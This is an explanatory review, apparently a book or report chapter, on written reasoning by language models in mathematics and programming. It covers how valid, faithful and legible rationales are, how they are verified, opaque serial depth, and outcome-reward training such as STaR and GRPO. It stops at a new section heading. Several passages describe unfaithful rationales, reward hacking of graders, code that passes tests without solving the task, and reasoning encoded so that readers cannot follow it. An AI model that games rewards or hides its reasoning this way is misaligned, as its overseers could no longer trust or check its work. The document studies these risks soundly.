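# Written reasoning in mathematics and programming: why it matters and how its correctness can be checked

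## What a rationale is, and what counts as correct in mathematics and code

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can solve mathematical problems and write programs. They usually write out some working in ordinary language before the final number or beside the finished program, and researchers call this a rationale. People read rationales to judge whether the answer is right and to learn how the model arrived at it. A rationale can be good for one purpose and useless for the other, so the terms need careful definition.

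### Terms

A rationale is reasoning in ordinary language that is meant to lead to or justify an answer, a proof or a program. It may be two lines or many pages long. A reasoning trace is the raw text that a model generates while it works, including false starts. The written-up solution is the tidier text that the model presents afterwards, which may leave out ideas from the trace or include arguments that never appeared in it.

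Most mathematical proofs, including those in textbooks and journals, are written in ordinary language mixed with symbols. A formal proof is written in an artificial language with fixed rules of inference, so software can check every step. A program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out. Its specification is a precise statement, separate from the program, of what the program must do. A test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects a piece of work, such as software, another trained model or a person.

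### From algebra problems to long traces

Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) made an early attempt to teach a machine mathematics through rationales in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*. They likened rationales to the working that examiners require of students, and collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with a rationale for each. In one problem, the task is to find the chance that two cards from a pack of 52 are both kings. The rationale counts 1,326 possible pairs and 6 pairs of kings, then divides to get 1/221. Their model wrote a rationale, doing arithmetic along the way, and then picked an option. It picked correctly 36.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five options, and the problems it got right mostly took one or two operations.

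Most earlier systems that explained their decisions produced the explanation afterwards. Ling and colleagues, who thought the order mattered, called such explanations "plausible sounding (but not necessarily accurate)". A rationale written before the answer can at least influence it.

Two papers from 2021 showed that models can perform much better when trained to write out intermediate steps. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level word problems that take between two and eight steps. The problem writers also wrote solutions in their own words, with instructions to explain as much as possible. A mid-sized model solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained on these solutions, but only 5.2% when trained to give the answer alone. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models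 to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad". Performance rose sharply on tasks that ranged from adding long numbers to working out what a program does when it runs.

Both of these methods required training. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that a large enough model needed none. The prompt gave eight worked examples before the question, each with its reasoning written out before the answer, and the model imitated the pattern. This raised the accuracy of Google's largest PaLM model on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%. Small models gained nothing and tended to produce fluent but illogical reasoning. The paper called the written reasoning a "chain of thought", which for mathematics means much the same as a rationale that precedes the answer.

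They also tried variations with another Google model, LaMDA, which solved 6.5% of the GSM8K problems without working and 14.3% with it. It solved 6.1% when the working came after the answer, and 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the working, to give it the extra computation without the content. So for that model the benefit depended on writing meaningful steps before the answer.

Developers soon moved from prompting for rationales to training on them. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) retrained a model on its own rationales that had reached the right answer. Developers have since taken the idea much further, and today's reasoning models write very long traces before they answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out that prominent published training recipes base the reward mainly on the final result and give no direct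 weight to what the trace contains.

### One word problem, four properties

A solution can have a correct answer. Its rationale can be valid, meaning that every step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. It can also be faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that actually produced the answer, and legible, meaning that a competent person can follow and check it in reasonable time. These properties are easy to confuse, but a very small problem is enough to show how they differ.

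A teacher buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 2 pencils to each of her 15 pupils. How many pencils does she have left?

A model might write "3 × 12 = 36 pencils bought, 15 × 2 = 30 given out, 36 − 30 = 6 left." Anyone can check in a few seconds that the answer is correct and the rationale is valid, but nobody can tell from the text whether the rationale is faithful.

Now suppose that the model writes 3 × 12 = 38, then 15 × 2 = 32, then 38 − 32 = 6. Each product is too high by 2, and the errors cancel, so the answer is correct but the rationale is invalid. The final subtraction is correct on its own. Under the annotation rules of *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking mathematical arguments step by step, it still counts as incorrect because it relies on earlier mistakes. The rationale would still be faithful if the model actually used 38 and 32 to reach 6, because the text would then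 accurately record its faulty arithmetic.

The opposite also happens. A rationale can have three sound lines and then end with a wrong answer, such as "The answer is 16".

For an example of an unfaithful rationale, suppose that the question has "(6)" printed after it and the model writes the same three good lines as above. Suppose also that if someone changes the bracket to "(7)", the model answers 7 and writes different lines to match. The model then got its answer from the bracket, and the lines played no part in producing it. The original answer is correct and its rationale is valid and legible, but the rationale misleads the reader about where the answer came from. Zelikman and colleagues deliberately set up something close to this. When their model failed a problem, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, had it write a rationale for that answer, and then trained it on the rationale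 with the hint deleted. A stored example written with a hint therefore looks just like one written without, though this doesn't prove that any particular rationale was unfaithful.

Legibility can also fail on its own. Suppose the model writes 3 × 15 = 51, then 21 × 2 = 42, then 51 − 42 = 6. This is the same calculation in base seven, where 15 stands for twelve and 51 for thirty-six, and every step is right. A reader who doesn't know about the change of base will see nonsense and reject a valid argument. On a hard problem, sheer length or a private shorthand could cause the same difficulty.

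In real model output, too, a correct answer can come with a faulty rationale. In one problem that Wei and colleagues reproduce, 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third go swimming, another third go into a cave, and the question is how many remain. The model calculated that 12 swam and 12 went into the cave, then gave 12 as the answer without subtracting either group from 36. The answer was correct only because the remaining third is also 12. Of the 50 correct answers they examined by hand, only one or two had bad reasoning behind them (the main text and the appendix give different counts). They suggest that it is hard to reach a correct free-form number by coincidence, and that this is much more likely to happen with multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

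Puduppully and colleagues found correct answers with invalid reasoning far more often in an artificial setting. They trained small models on computer-generated word problems, for which a program could check each step against the quantities it should use. On problems like those in training, a correct answer almost always came with a valid trace. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. In about half of those invalid traces, a reader could not spot any error without going back to the problem. In one invalid trace, the model got a total wrong. The problem then defined a second quantity as 5 more than that total, and the answer as 9 times the difference between the two. That difference is 5 whatever the total is, so the mistake did not affect the answer.

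That percentage should be discounted somewhat. All the numbers in these problems lie between 0 and 22, and multiplying by zero wipes out any earlier error, so a wrong step is more likely to still lead to a correct answer than in ordinary arithmetic. The paper warns against applying the figure to frontier systems, and it did not measure faithfulness. The experiment does show that the two properties can coincide on familiar problems and diverge on harder ones, even when every training example was valid.

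### What "correct" means for an answer, a proof and a program

The answer to a numerical problem can be compared with a reference, but someone has to decide what counts as the same answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on mathematics, physics and chemistry, accepted a number within 5% of the reference and a formula if it was algebraically equivalent. The 5% tolerance suits a physical estimate, but it would be odd for counting pencils, because it would accept 41 when the correct answer is 40.

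Comparison of this kind takes little effort and settles most disputes, but it ignores the rationale. Ren and colleagues used an automatic judge to identify answers that were credited as correct but reached by a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or extending a pattern from a few cases. Across the frontier models they tested, the judge classified between 8.2% and 44.1% of the credited answers as shortcuts. These figures are rough, because the judge agreed with human experts about 75% of the time and missed about 40% of the shortcuts they had found. By the paper's figures, the experts had passed roughly a third of the solutions it flagged.

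Their count may also include valid solutions. One of their examples asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the size of the primes, searched nearby, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. The authors class this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory that the problem was meant to exercise. However, a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so once the product matches, no other answer is possible. The conclusion therefore follows, which makes the solution valid in the sense used above. Guessing a pattern from three cases is not valid, because the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

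Proof problems have no reference answer to check against. If the task is to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the question already states the conclusion, and the solution consists entirely of the argument. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one of two reasons why rewarding final answers is not enough. The other is that a right answer can come from flawed logic or lucky errors. A correct proof is therefore one that is valid and complete. Completeness is partly a matter of judgement, since every proof in ordinary language leaves something out.

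Researchers who grade machine-written proofs have had to write down how much may go missing, and their rules differ:

- Shao and colleagues give 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or a critical gap.
- The instructions in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) allow only yes or no, and yes covers anything that would earn at least 5 points out of 7 in a competition. A proof fails if it calls a step trivial when the step isn't obvious, or if it skips heavy algebra, even with the method outlined.
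- Under the rules of *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a claim counts only if the proof itself justifies it adequately. Unusual lemmas or a different order of steps cost nothing.

A proof that overlooks one special case, which a reader could easily fill in, would probably pass under the 5-out-of-7 rule and get 0.5 on the three-level scale, but *Hard2Verify* would require its annotators to mark the omission as an error. The share of problems a model is reported to have proved therefore depends on the grading rules as well as on the proofs. A formal proof avoids this disagreement because the language fixes which inferences are legal, so "clearly" can't justify a step. Someone must still check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem.

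Whether a program is correct depends on what it was supposed to do. Suppose a customer wants a program that splits a restaurant bill equally, and three people owe 100 pence. One program charges each of them 33 pence, which leaves a penny unpaid. Another charges 34, 33 and 33 pence, which is not quite equal. Neither is wrong until somebody says whether the shares must add up to the bill. If the specification requires that they do, and that no two shares differ by more than a penny, the first program is wrong and the second is right. In everyday work there may be no written specification, and the customer discovers what was required only when the penny goes missing. A test with a bill of 90 pence would not have revealed the problem, since both programs charge 30 pence each and pass.

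The four properties also apply to code. The computer executes the program text itself, so the program certainly produced the output, but the rationale beside it may be wrong about what the program does. For example, a model may write that its code rounds every share down when the code also hands out the spare pennies. The explanation is then false even though the program meets the specification.

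Each kind of work has its own verifiers. An answer checker compares a final result with a reference. A trained grader is a model that reads a solution and estimates whether it is correct. A process reward model is a trained grader that scores every step. A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks formal proofs. A test suite is a set of tests that a program has to pass. A program verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. A human reader can attempt any of these jobs, given enough time and knowledge.

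Some of these "verifiers" check less than the name implies. Cobbe and colleagues trained an early one to pick the best of 100 attempts at each GSM8K problem, and it improved results considerably. They labelled its training examples only by whether the final answer was right, and noted that some solutions with flawed reasoning were therefore labelled correct. The pencil solution with the cancelling errors, 38 and 32, would have been labelled correct too.

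## Why written steps may matter most in mathematics and code

In mathematics and code, a model may often need written steps to reach the answer, even when a checker marks only the final number. Current models can do only a limited amount of step-by-step calculation without writing anything down, and in experiments written steps have helped most on tasks that need such calculation. Each step also builds on earlier ones, so a single uncaught mistake can invalidate every step after it.

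### A fixed amount of computation per token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. To produce a token, the model passes all the text so far through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. A longer prompt gives each layer more to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. The only result that returns to the bottom layer is the token itself, which becomes part of the text the model processes to produce the next one. A model that writes 500 tokens before it answers therefore makes 500 passes, and each can build on the last.

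Some calculations suit this design, such as adding a thousand numbers, where a model can work on many partial sums at the same time because the order doesn't matter. Following five balls under five cups through a long list of swaps is harder to split up, because the effect of the tenth swap depends on where the first nine left the balls. The cups are an example of a finite-state machine, a system with a limited number of states that moves from one to another as it reads its input. Tracing a program by hand is a similar task, and so are many long derivations.

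In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved how much a transformer could compute if the number of tokens it wrote before answering grew with the length of the problem, n.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve (the class TC⁰) | Cannot follow every finite-state machine |
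| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory (the class L) | Cannot always tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
| Proportional to n | At least everything that a finite-state machine can do | Can follow the cups |
| Polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) | Can find the route, or solve systems of linear equations |

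For a problem of n = 1,000 symbols, log n is only about 10, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem that so few steps would help with. They proved the positive results by showing how a transformer could imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step of the machine. Conversely, roughly t² + n² steps are enough for a Turing machine to imitate a transformer that writes t tokens, so writing adds a great deal of power but not an unlimited amount.

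These theorems have important limits. The negative results rest on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The positive results use a slightly idealised transformer and show only that suitable network settings exist. Training may never find those settings. All the theorems describe what happens as problems get longer, so we can't use them to predict the length at which a particular model will fail.

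*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a calculation small transformers can do without written steps. The hardest task amounts to applying a list of rotations to an object with 60 possible orientations. Models that wrote down the orientation after every rotation always gave the right final answer, for lists of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced these written steps with filler, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, the same as guessing. Models that had learned to do the task without written steps could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. Even a few layers can therefore do quite a long calculation, and large models have many more than eight.

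They also tested open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run, on mathematics problems. They let each model finish its trace, replaced the trace with filler, and made the model answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. On the 2024 AIME, an American school contest, the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, fell by 82 points.

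He and colleagues read the remaining 13% to 33% as the part of the benchmark that needs no serial calculation. That reading seems too strong, because a model that has learned to answer from its trace may do badly with filler for reasons unrelated to depth. Their own results suggest this, since the large models without their traces did just as badly on an easier version of the rotation task, which a single pass can solve in theory. The experiment shows that these models depend heavily on their traces, but a model with different training might need them less.

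### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, tried to measure how much a model can work out between one readable output and the next. They treat the network as a circuit of operations that each combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one number. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations, each depending on the one before, that passes through no interpretable point. In an ordinary language model, every written token counts as an interpretable point.

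They give the example of a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function, which takes 2 operations in a row. Each unit in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by weights at the same time (1 operation), adds the results in pairs (2) and applies a function (1), which takes 4 more. The output multiplies (1) and adds (2), which takes another 3, so the total depth is 9. With eight units in each hidden layer instead of four, the depth would be only 11.

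Many different circuits can compute the same function, so the formal definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size. Without the limit on size, a gigantic look-up table could make almost any computation look shallow. Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large model, so the researchers calculated upper bounds. At the maximum text length, the bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length adds only 20 to the bound for the largest model. These figures count additions and multiplications, and a single step of human-like reasoning might take a great many of them.

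The measure is more useful for comparing designs, but the comparison depends on what counts as interpretable. DiffusionGemma, for instance, drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it, usually 12 to 16 times and at most 48. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can read the intermediate drafts. If they can't, the depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of revisions.

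### Where written steps have raised accuracy

In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (CoT is short for chain of thought), Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) investigated which subjects benefit from written reasoning. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a model's accuracy with and without written reasoning, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. Written reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network, 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other categories together, accuracy averaged 56.8% with written reasoning and 56.1% without.

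Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets had similar results, with gains as large as 66.9 points on the GSM8K word problems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement came from cases where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

To find out why, they separated planning from calculation. A model first turned a word problem into a short Python program, which served as its plan. Then the model stated the answer immediately, the model worked through the program in writing, or a computer ran the program. The plan alone did not account for most of the gain. Working through it in writing helped much more, and running it on a computer usually did better still. This fits the argument about serial computation, because the written steps mainly helped the model carry out a calculation and keep track of it. It also means a model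 with access to a computer can leave much of the calculation out of its text.

The evidence for programming is less direct, because the symbolic tasks in this study were ones that a program could solve, and solving them is different from writing the program.

Sprague and colleagues tested models that were prompted to write out steps, so their results may not apply to today's reasoning models. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) tested six strong models on artificial logic problems with reasoning depths from 4 to 32. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, was close to guessing by depth 8. DeepSeek-V3.1, run without a reasoning trace, was close to guessing by depth 20. The reasoning models handled greater depths, but their accuracy also fell as depth increased.

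*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) compared four reasoning models across areas of mathematics and found that longer traces often went with lower accuracy. This is only weak evidence that extra writing reduces accuracy, since models probably write more on problems that are harder for them. These later studies also cover only mathematics and logic, so they can't show whether the contrast Sprague and colleagues found with other subjects still holds.

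### How errors compound

If a model gets each step of a 100-step solution right 99% of the time, the chance that every step is right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, assuming that errors are independent and nothing catches them. Raising the accuracy to 99.9% per step raises that chance to about 90%, while lengthening the solution to 500 steps at 99% accuracy lowers it to less than 1%.

Even small error rates matter a lot in mathematics and programming because one error can ruin the whole result, whereas a history essay with one wrong date in a hundred is still mostly right. A proof that relies on a false statement doesn't prove its conclusion, and one wrong line can make a program fail on every input.

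The 37% figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose instead that all errors come from misreading the problem, so that 1% of solutions are wrong at every step and the other 99% have no errors. The average reliability is still 99% per step. It is also 99% if every solution contains exactly one error, but then no solution is fully correct.

The calculation also assumes that the model never corrects an error and that every error makes the final answer wrong. If a model corrects nine in ten of its mistakes, 99% reliability per step becomes 99.9%, and the chance of success rises from 37% to about 90%. Some mistakes are also harmless, like the two in the pencil problem that cancelled out.

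Real models can also do worse than they would if every step carried the same independent risk of error. In the rotation task of He and colleagues, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time with 4 rotations when it could write a full trace. Under that assumption, it should have been right about 38% of the time with 8 rotations and 24% with 12. It was right 29% of the time with 8 and no more than 7.5% with 12. Either each step became less reliable as the list grew, or the longer problems caused some other difficulty.

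Mistakes can compound whether or not a model writes out its steps, but the model or a separate verifier can go back over written ones. He et al. point out that this works only if the steps are small. A trained grader that reads a solution in a single pass has the same limited depth as any other transformer. It can check a step that follows from earlier ones by a short calculation, but if the solution skips a long calculation, the grader can't confirm the result without redoing the work.

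### Computation without readable steps

Some models can now do a surprising amount of arithmetic without writing out any steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) made 13 models answer immediately. The tasks included multiplying two four-digit numbers and evaluating an expression with five to seven nested operations. GPT-5.2 got 33.2% of the multiplications and 23.2% of the nested expressions right, while GPT-5.5, a later model from the same developer, got 98.5% and 99.8%. The researchers could not fix the opening words of either model's reply, as they did for most of the others, and they warn that this may have affected the scores. Even so, a problem that one model can't do without written steps may be easy for its successor. This is compatible with the theorems, which only rule out success on ever longer problems.

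Meaningless text can also help, though earlier models did not benefit from it. A row of dots did not help LaMDA, and *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than when they answered directly. The paper also cautions that larger models might behave differently.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested models on small systems of equations, with filler such as dots or a counting sequence placed between the question and the answer. A shortened version of one problem gives the variables ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 and asks for 3da − 79. The model has to work out that da is 81 to reach the answer, 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such problems from 31% to 61%.

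The researchers then found intermediate values in the model's internal state at the filler positions. Across four kinds of task and two models, their method recovered these values in 82% to 94% of cases, with another language model helping to interpret the output. On the equations, the pattern looked more like the model's usual single-pass calculation spread over extra positions than like a written derivation. This fits the theory, since filler has the same content whatever the problem and so can't carry a result from one pass to the next. It gives the model more room for parallel work but doesn't let it do more steps in sequence.

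The benefit of filler also varies a lot between models. In tests by Baherwani and colleagues, counting from 1 to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on the nested expressions from 45.8% to 57.0%, while several other models gained nothing. The researchers describe the gains as small compared with those from written reasoning. In one experiment with Qwen3-235B, filler still helped when the filler positions had no access to the question, so at least some of the benefit must come from something other than work on the question at those positions.

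A more serious objection to the idea that long calculations need text is that a model can reason in hidden vectors, the long lists of numbers that represent its internal state. In the COCONUT method, the model feeds its last hidden vector back to the bottom layer instead of a token, so it can make many passes in sequence without writing any text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that, if nobody can interpret the vectors, opaque serial depth grows in proportion to the number of hidden steps. With 1,000 such steps, the bound for the largest Gemma 3 model would rise from 11,662 to more than 11 million.

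Long serial calculations therefore need some way to carry intermediate results from one pass to the next. Most current models use text for this, but text is not required. Developers have a reason to look for alternatives, because a model that writes less can be cheaper to run.

Even when a model needs its text to reach an answer, the text may be unreadable or false. A model could track the balls and cups by writing the name of a different city for each arrangement. The calculation would depend on every word, but a reader who didn't know what each city stood for would learn nothing from it. The model could also swap the names of two balls in every line and correct for this at the end, so that its written steps were false even though its answer was right. The theorems in *Ceiling of a Task* allow for both cases, since they require only that the trace carry information forward.

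Measures of depth can also fail to detect unreadable reasoning. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) considers a simpler definition that counts any small, discrete output as interpretable. Under that definition, a model that reasons in invented symbols has the same low opaque depth as one that reasons in English. Some experimental evidence also suggests that text can be useful without making sense. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on lightly scrambled traces and found that the models answered almost as accurately as before, although none of the traces they wrote was valid.

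## Training models on rationales when only the answer is rewarded

Rewarding a model only for right answers trains it to write text that helps it reach them, but does not directly train it to make that text a valid argument. This training has still greatly improved performance in mathematics and programming.

### STaR

STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", is an early example. Zelikman and colleagues had thousands of problems with correct answers but only a handful of written rationales. They worked with GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and repeated the same steps many times:

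1. Show the model a few worked examples, then have it write a rationale and an answer for each training problem.
2. Keep the rationales that end in the correct answer and discard the rest.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, add the correct answer as a hint and have the model write a new rationale. Keep it if it reaches that answer, and delete the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original model, which means training it further, on all the rationales kept.
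5. Go back to step 1 with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy no longer improves.

Without the hints in step 3, the model learns nothing from problems it fails, so progress eventually stops. On two-digit addition, the hints raised accuracy from less than 1% to 32% after one round. Without them, the model generally had to master shorter sums before it made progress on longer ones.

After 16 rounds, the model got 89.5% of sums with up to five digits right, compared with 76.3% for a model trained without rationales. On the GSM8K word problems, it scored 10.7%, or 10.1% without hints. GPT-J scored 5.8% when trained to give answers directly and 3.1% when only given worked examples in the prompt. The GSM8K scores are low by today's standards, but the model had learned almost entirely from rationales that no person wrote or checked.

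The method assumes that rationales with correct answers are better than rationales with wrong ones. Zelikman and colleagues found that this assumption failed when they made the model's output more random to collect more correct answers. The model then reached more correct answers through incorrect reasoning. On addition, the working it learned to write became meaningless and its accuracy stopped improving. They left open the problem of filtering out bad reasoning that comes with a correct answer.

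### Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards

STaR discards wrong answers, whereas reinforcement learning can also learn from them. The model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes higher-reward attempts more likely and lower-reward ones less likely. An outcome reward depends only on the result.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the company DeepSeek, describes the best-known published method for this kind of training. The developers started with a base model, which had learned to predict text but had no special training in reasoning. The model made 16 attempts at each question. The developers rewarded correct answers, using a simple program that compared the final answer with a reference for mathematics or ran test cases for code. They also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Neither reward depended on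 the content of the reasoning.

The training rule, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same question. The result is the attempt's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the rewards in the group.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the pencil problem and two of them reach the correct answer, 6. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If all eight follow the required format, the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels when the mean is subtracted.

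Training then makes the text of the two correct attempts more likely and the text of the other six less likely. It also limits the size of each change and penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself.

Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage. If one of the two attempts with the right answer is valid and the other contains the false products 38 and 32, both get +1.73, and training reinforces the false products too. If another attempt correctly calculates 36 and 30 but then writes 36 − 30 = 5, it gets −0.58, and training discourages its two good steps along with the bad one. Over many attempts, good steps should usually appear in more successes than failures, which helps correct these errors. The correction is weak when a bad step also tends to lead to the right answer.

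The advantage also depends on how hard the question is for the model. If seven of the eight attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets +0.38 and the single failure gets −2.65. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the rewards are the same and the model has no difference to learn from. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two of the many variants of the rule. DAPO leaves out questions on which every attempt fails. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, which would make the advantages in the first example +0.75 and −0.25. Under both variants, an attempt that reaches the right answer through a mistake is still rewarded as much as a valid solution.

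DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised its score to 86.7%. Its traces grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this. The traces sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so when the developers trained the later model, R1, they added readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language.

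### Why mathematics and code suit this method

A computer can mark millions of numerical answers or run millions of tests at little cost, without a person judging each attempt. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes reinforcement learning of this kind as "fundamentally constrained" to tasks that allow such checks. Simple rules are also harder to exploit than a trained grader. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided trained graders, including process reward models, because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. Most of the projects listed in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's results, rewarded only accuracy, or accuracy and format.

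Free-form answers are also hard to get right by luck, as Wei and colleagues noted. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that right answers with wrong reasoning were extremely rare on MATH-500 in every model tested, and gives the same explanation. When models in the same paper chose the better of two responses and explained the choice, the rate of correct choices with flawed explanations was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An outcome reward would therefore be a much worse guide to good reasoning on a two-way choice than on a typical mathematics problem.

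Even in mathematics, an outcome reward doesn't check whether a rationale is valid, faithful or legible. It also can't be used on proof problems. In programming, a false explanation of a working program doesn't reduce the model's reward, and a program that passes its tests without solving the problem earns the full reward.

Two theoretical papers describe what can go wrong. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) points out that a model could guess or recall the answer first, then write a plausible justification and still earn full reward. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes that the checker can't identify which intermediate choices led to success, so a model may keep earning rewards while relying on incorrect steps. The paper also proves that training can fail to teach even very simple combinations of steps if the base model is poor. STaR ran into this problem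 in practice when GPT-2, an older and smaller model than GPT-J, could not get started even on addition.

### A test in which software checks every step

The artificial word problems that Puduppully and colleagues used to study invalid traces came from a generator called iGSM.

In one problem, the task is to find the number of organs in a salt marsh where manatees live. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). Each marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, which makes 21, and each manatee also has 21 salivary glands, one for every manatee in a marsh. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, like hours on a clock, so there are 21 + 18 = 16 organs per manatee and 21 × 16 = 14 organs per marsh. The problem also includes walruses, which don't affect the answer.

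The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations. In the main experiment, every training example had a valid trace with no unnecessary steps. They tested the models on problems of up to 23 operations with a checker that applied four rules:

- The trace must define each quantity before using it.
- Each step must use exactly the quantities that the problem requires.
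- The arithmetic must be right.
- The last step must define the quantity in the question.

With 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers had an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% with 20 operations, 12.5% with 21, 21.4% with 22 and 31.6% with 23. Doubling the length of training made little difference.

The last figure comes from 750 invalid traces among 2,376 correct answers. The checker could not parse 352 of them, and 14 others broke rules about defining quantities. The remaining 384 failed only when the checker compared them with the problem. In 234 of these, a step used the wrong quantity but got the right value. In another 119, a wrong value had no effect because the model later multiplied it by zero.

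Some of these traces might satisfy a human reader. The researchers explain that the checker would reject a solution to the manatee problem that added the number of manatees, instead of the number of salivary glands, to the number of ilea. But the problem says there are as many manatees as salivary glands, so the step follows. The checker can also be too lenient, because it doesn't check whether a step should add or multiply. On the hardest problems, it accepted 109 traces that led to wrong answers. The 31.6% is therefore exact under the checker's rules but only approximates the rate of invalid reasoning in the ordinary sense.

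The researchers then trained other models on damaged traces. For the "swapped" model, they paired each problem with the trace of an unrelated problem but kept the correct answer. For the "shuffled" models, they jumbled the words and symbols in the opening sentences of each trace and left the later sentences alone. They trained another model to answer with no trace. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

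| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

None of the traces from the swapped or shuffled models was valid. The swapped model still answered about 82% of the familiar problems correctly while writing solutions to other problems. However, nearly half of the familiar problems had four operations or fewer, and the model with no trace did better, so the swapped traces seem to have been useless. On the longest problems, both models scored little more than the roughly 15% that a model would get by always answering zero.

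The model trained on traces with 30% of sentences shuffled solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the model trained without traces. The shuffled text still contains the names and values, and the later sentences are intact, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each part contributes. The model trained with 10% of sentences shuffled did slightly better than the one trained on valid traces, but this means little because two training runs with the same recipe differed by about ten points on the hardest problems.

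The study also tested whether these models plan their solutions, as earlier researchers had inferred from traces that calculated only the quantities needed. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated everything in the problem, and only 40% of its traces on 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model. When they gave the original model familiar kinds of problem but asked about a quantity in the middle of the calculation, it sometimes continued towards the quantity in the old question. At least some of the apparent planning was therefore a habit learned from the training examples.

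These models were very small, worked on artificial problems, and learned by imitating traces, without any outcome reward. The study therefore can't show how reinforcement learning would have affected them. It also did not measure faithfulness.

### How often larger models are right for the wrong reasons

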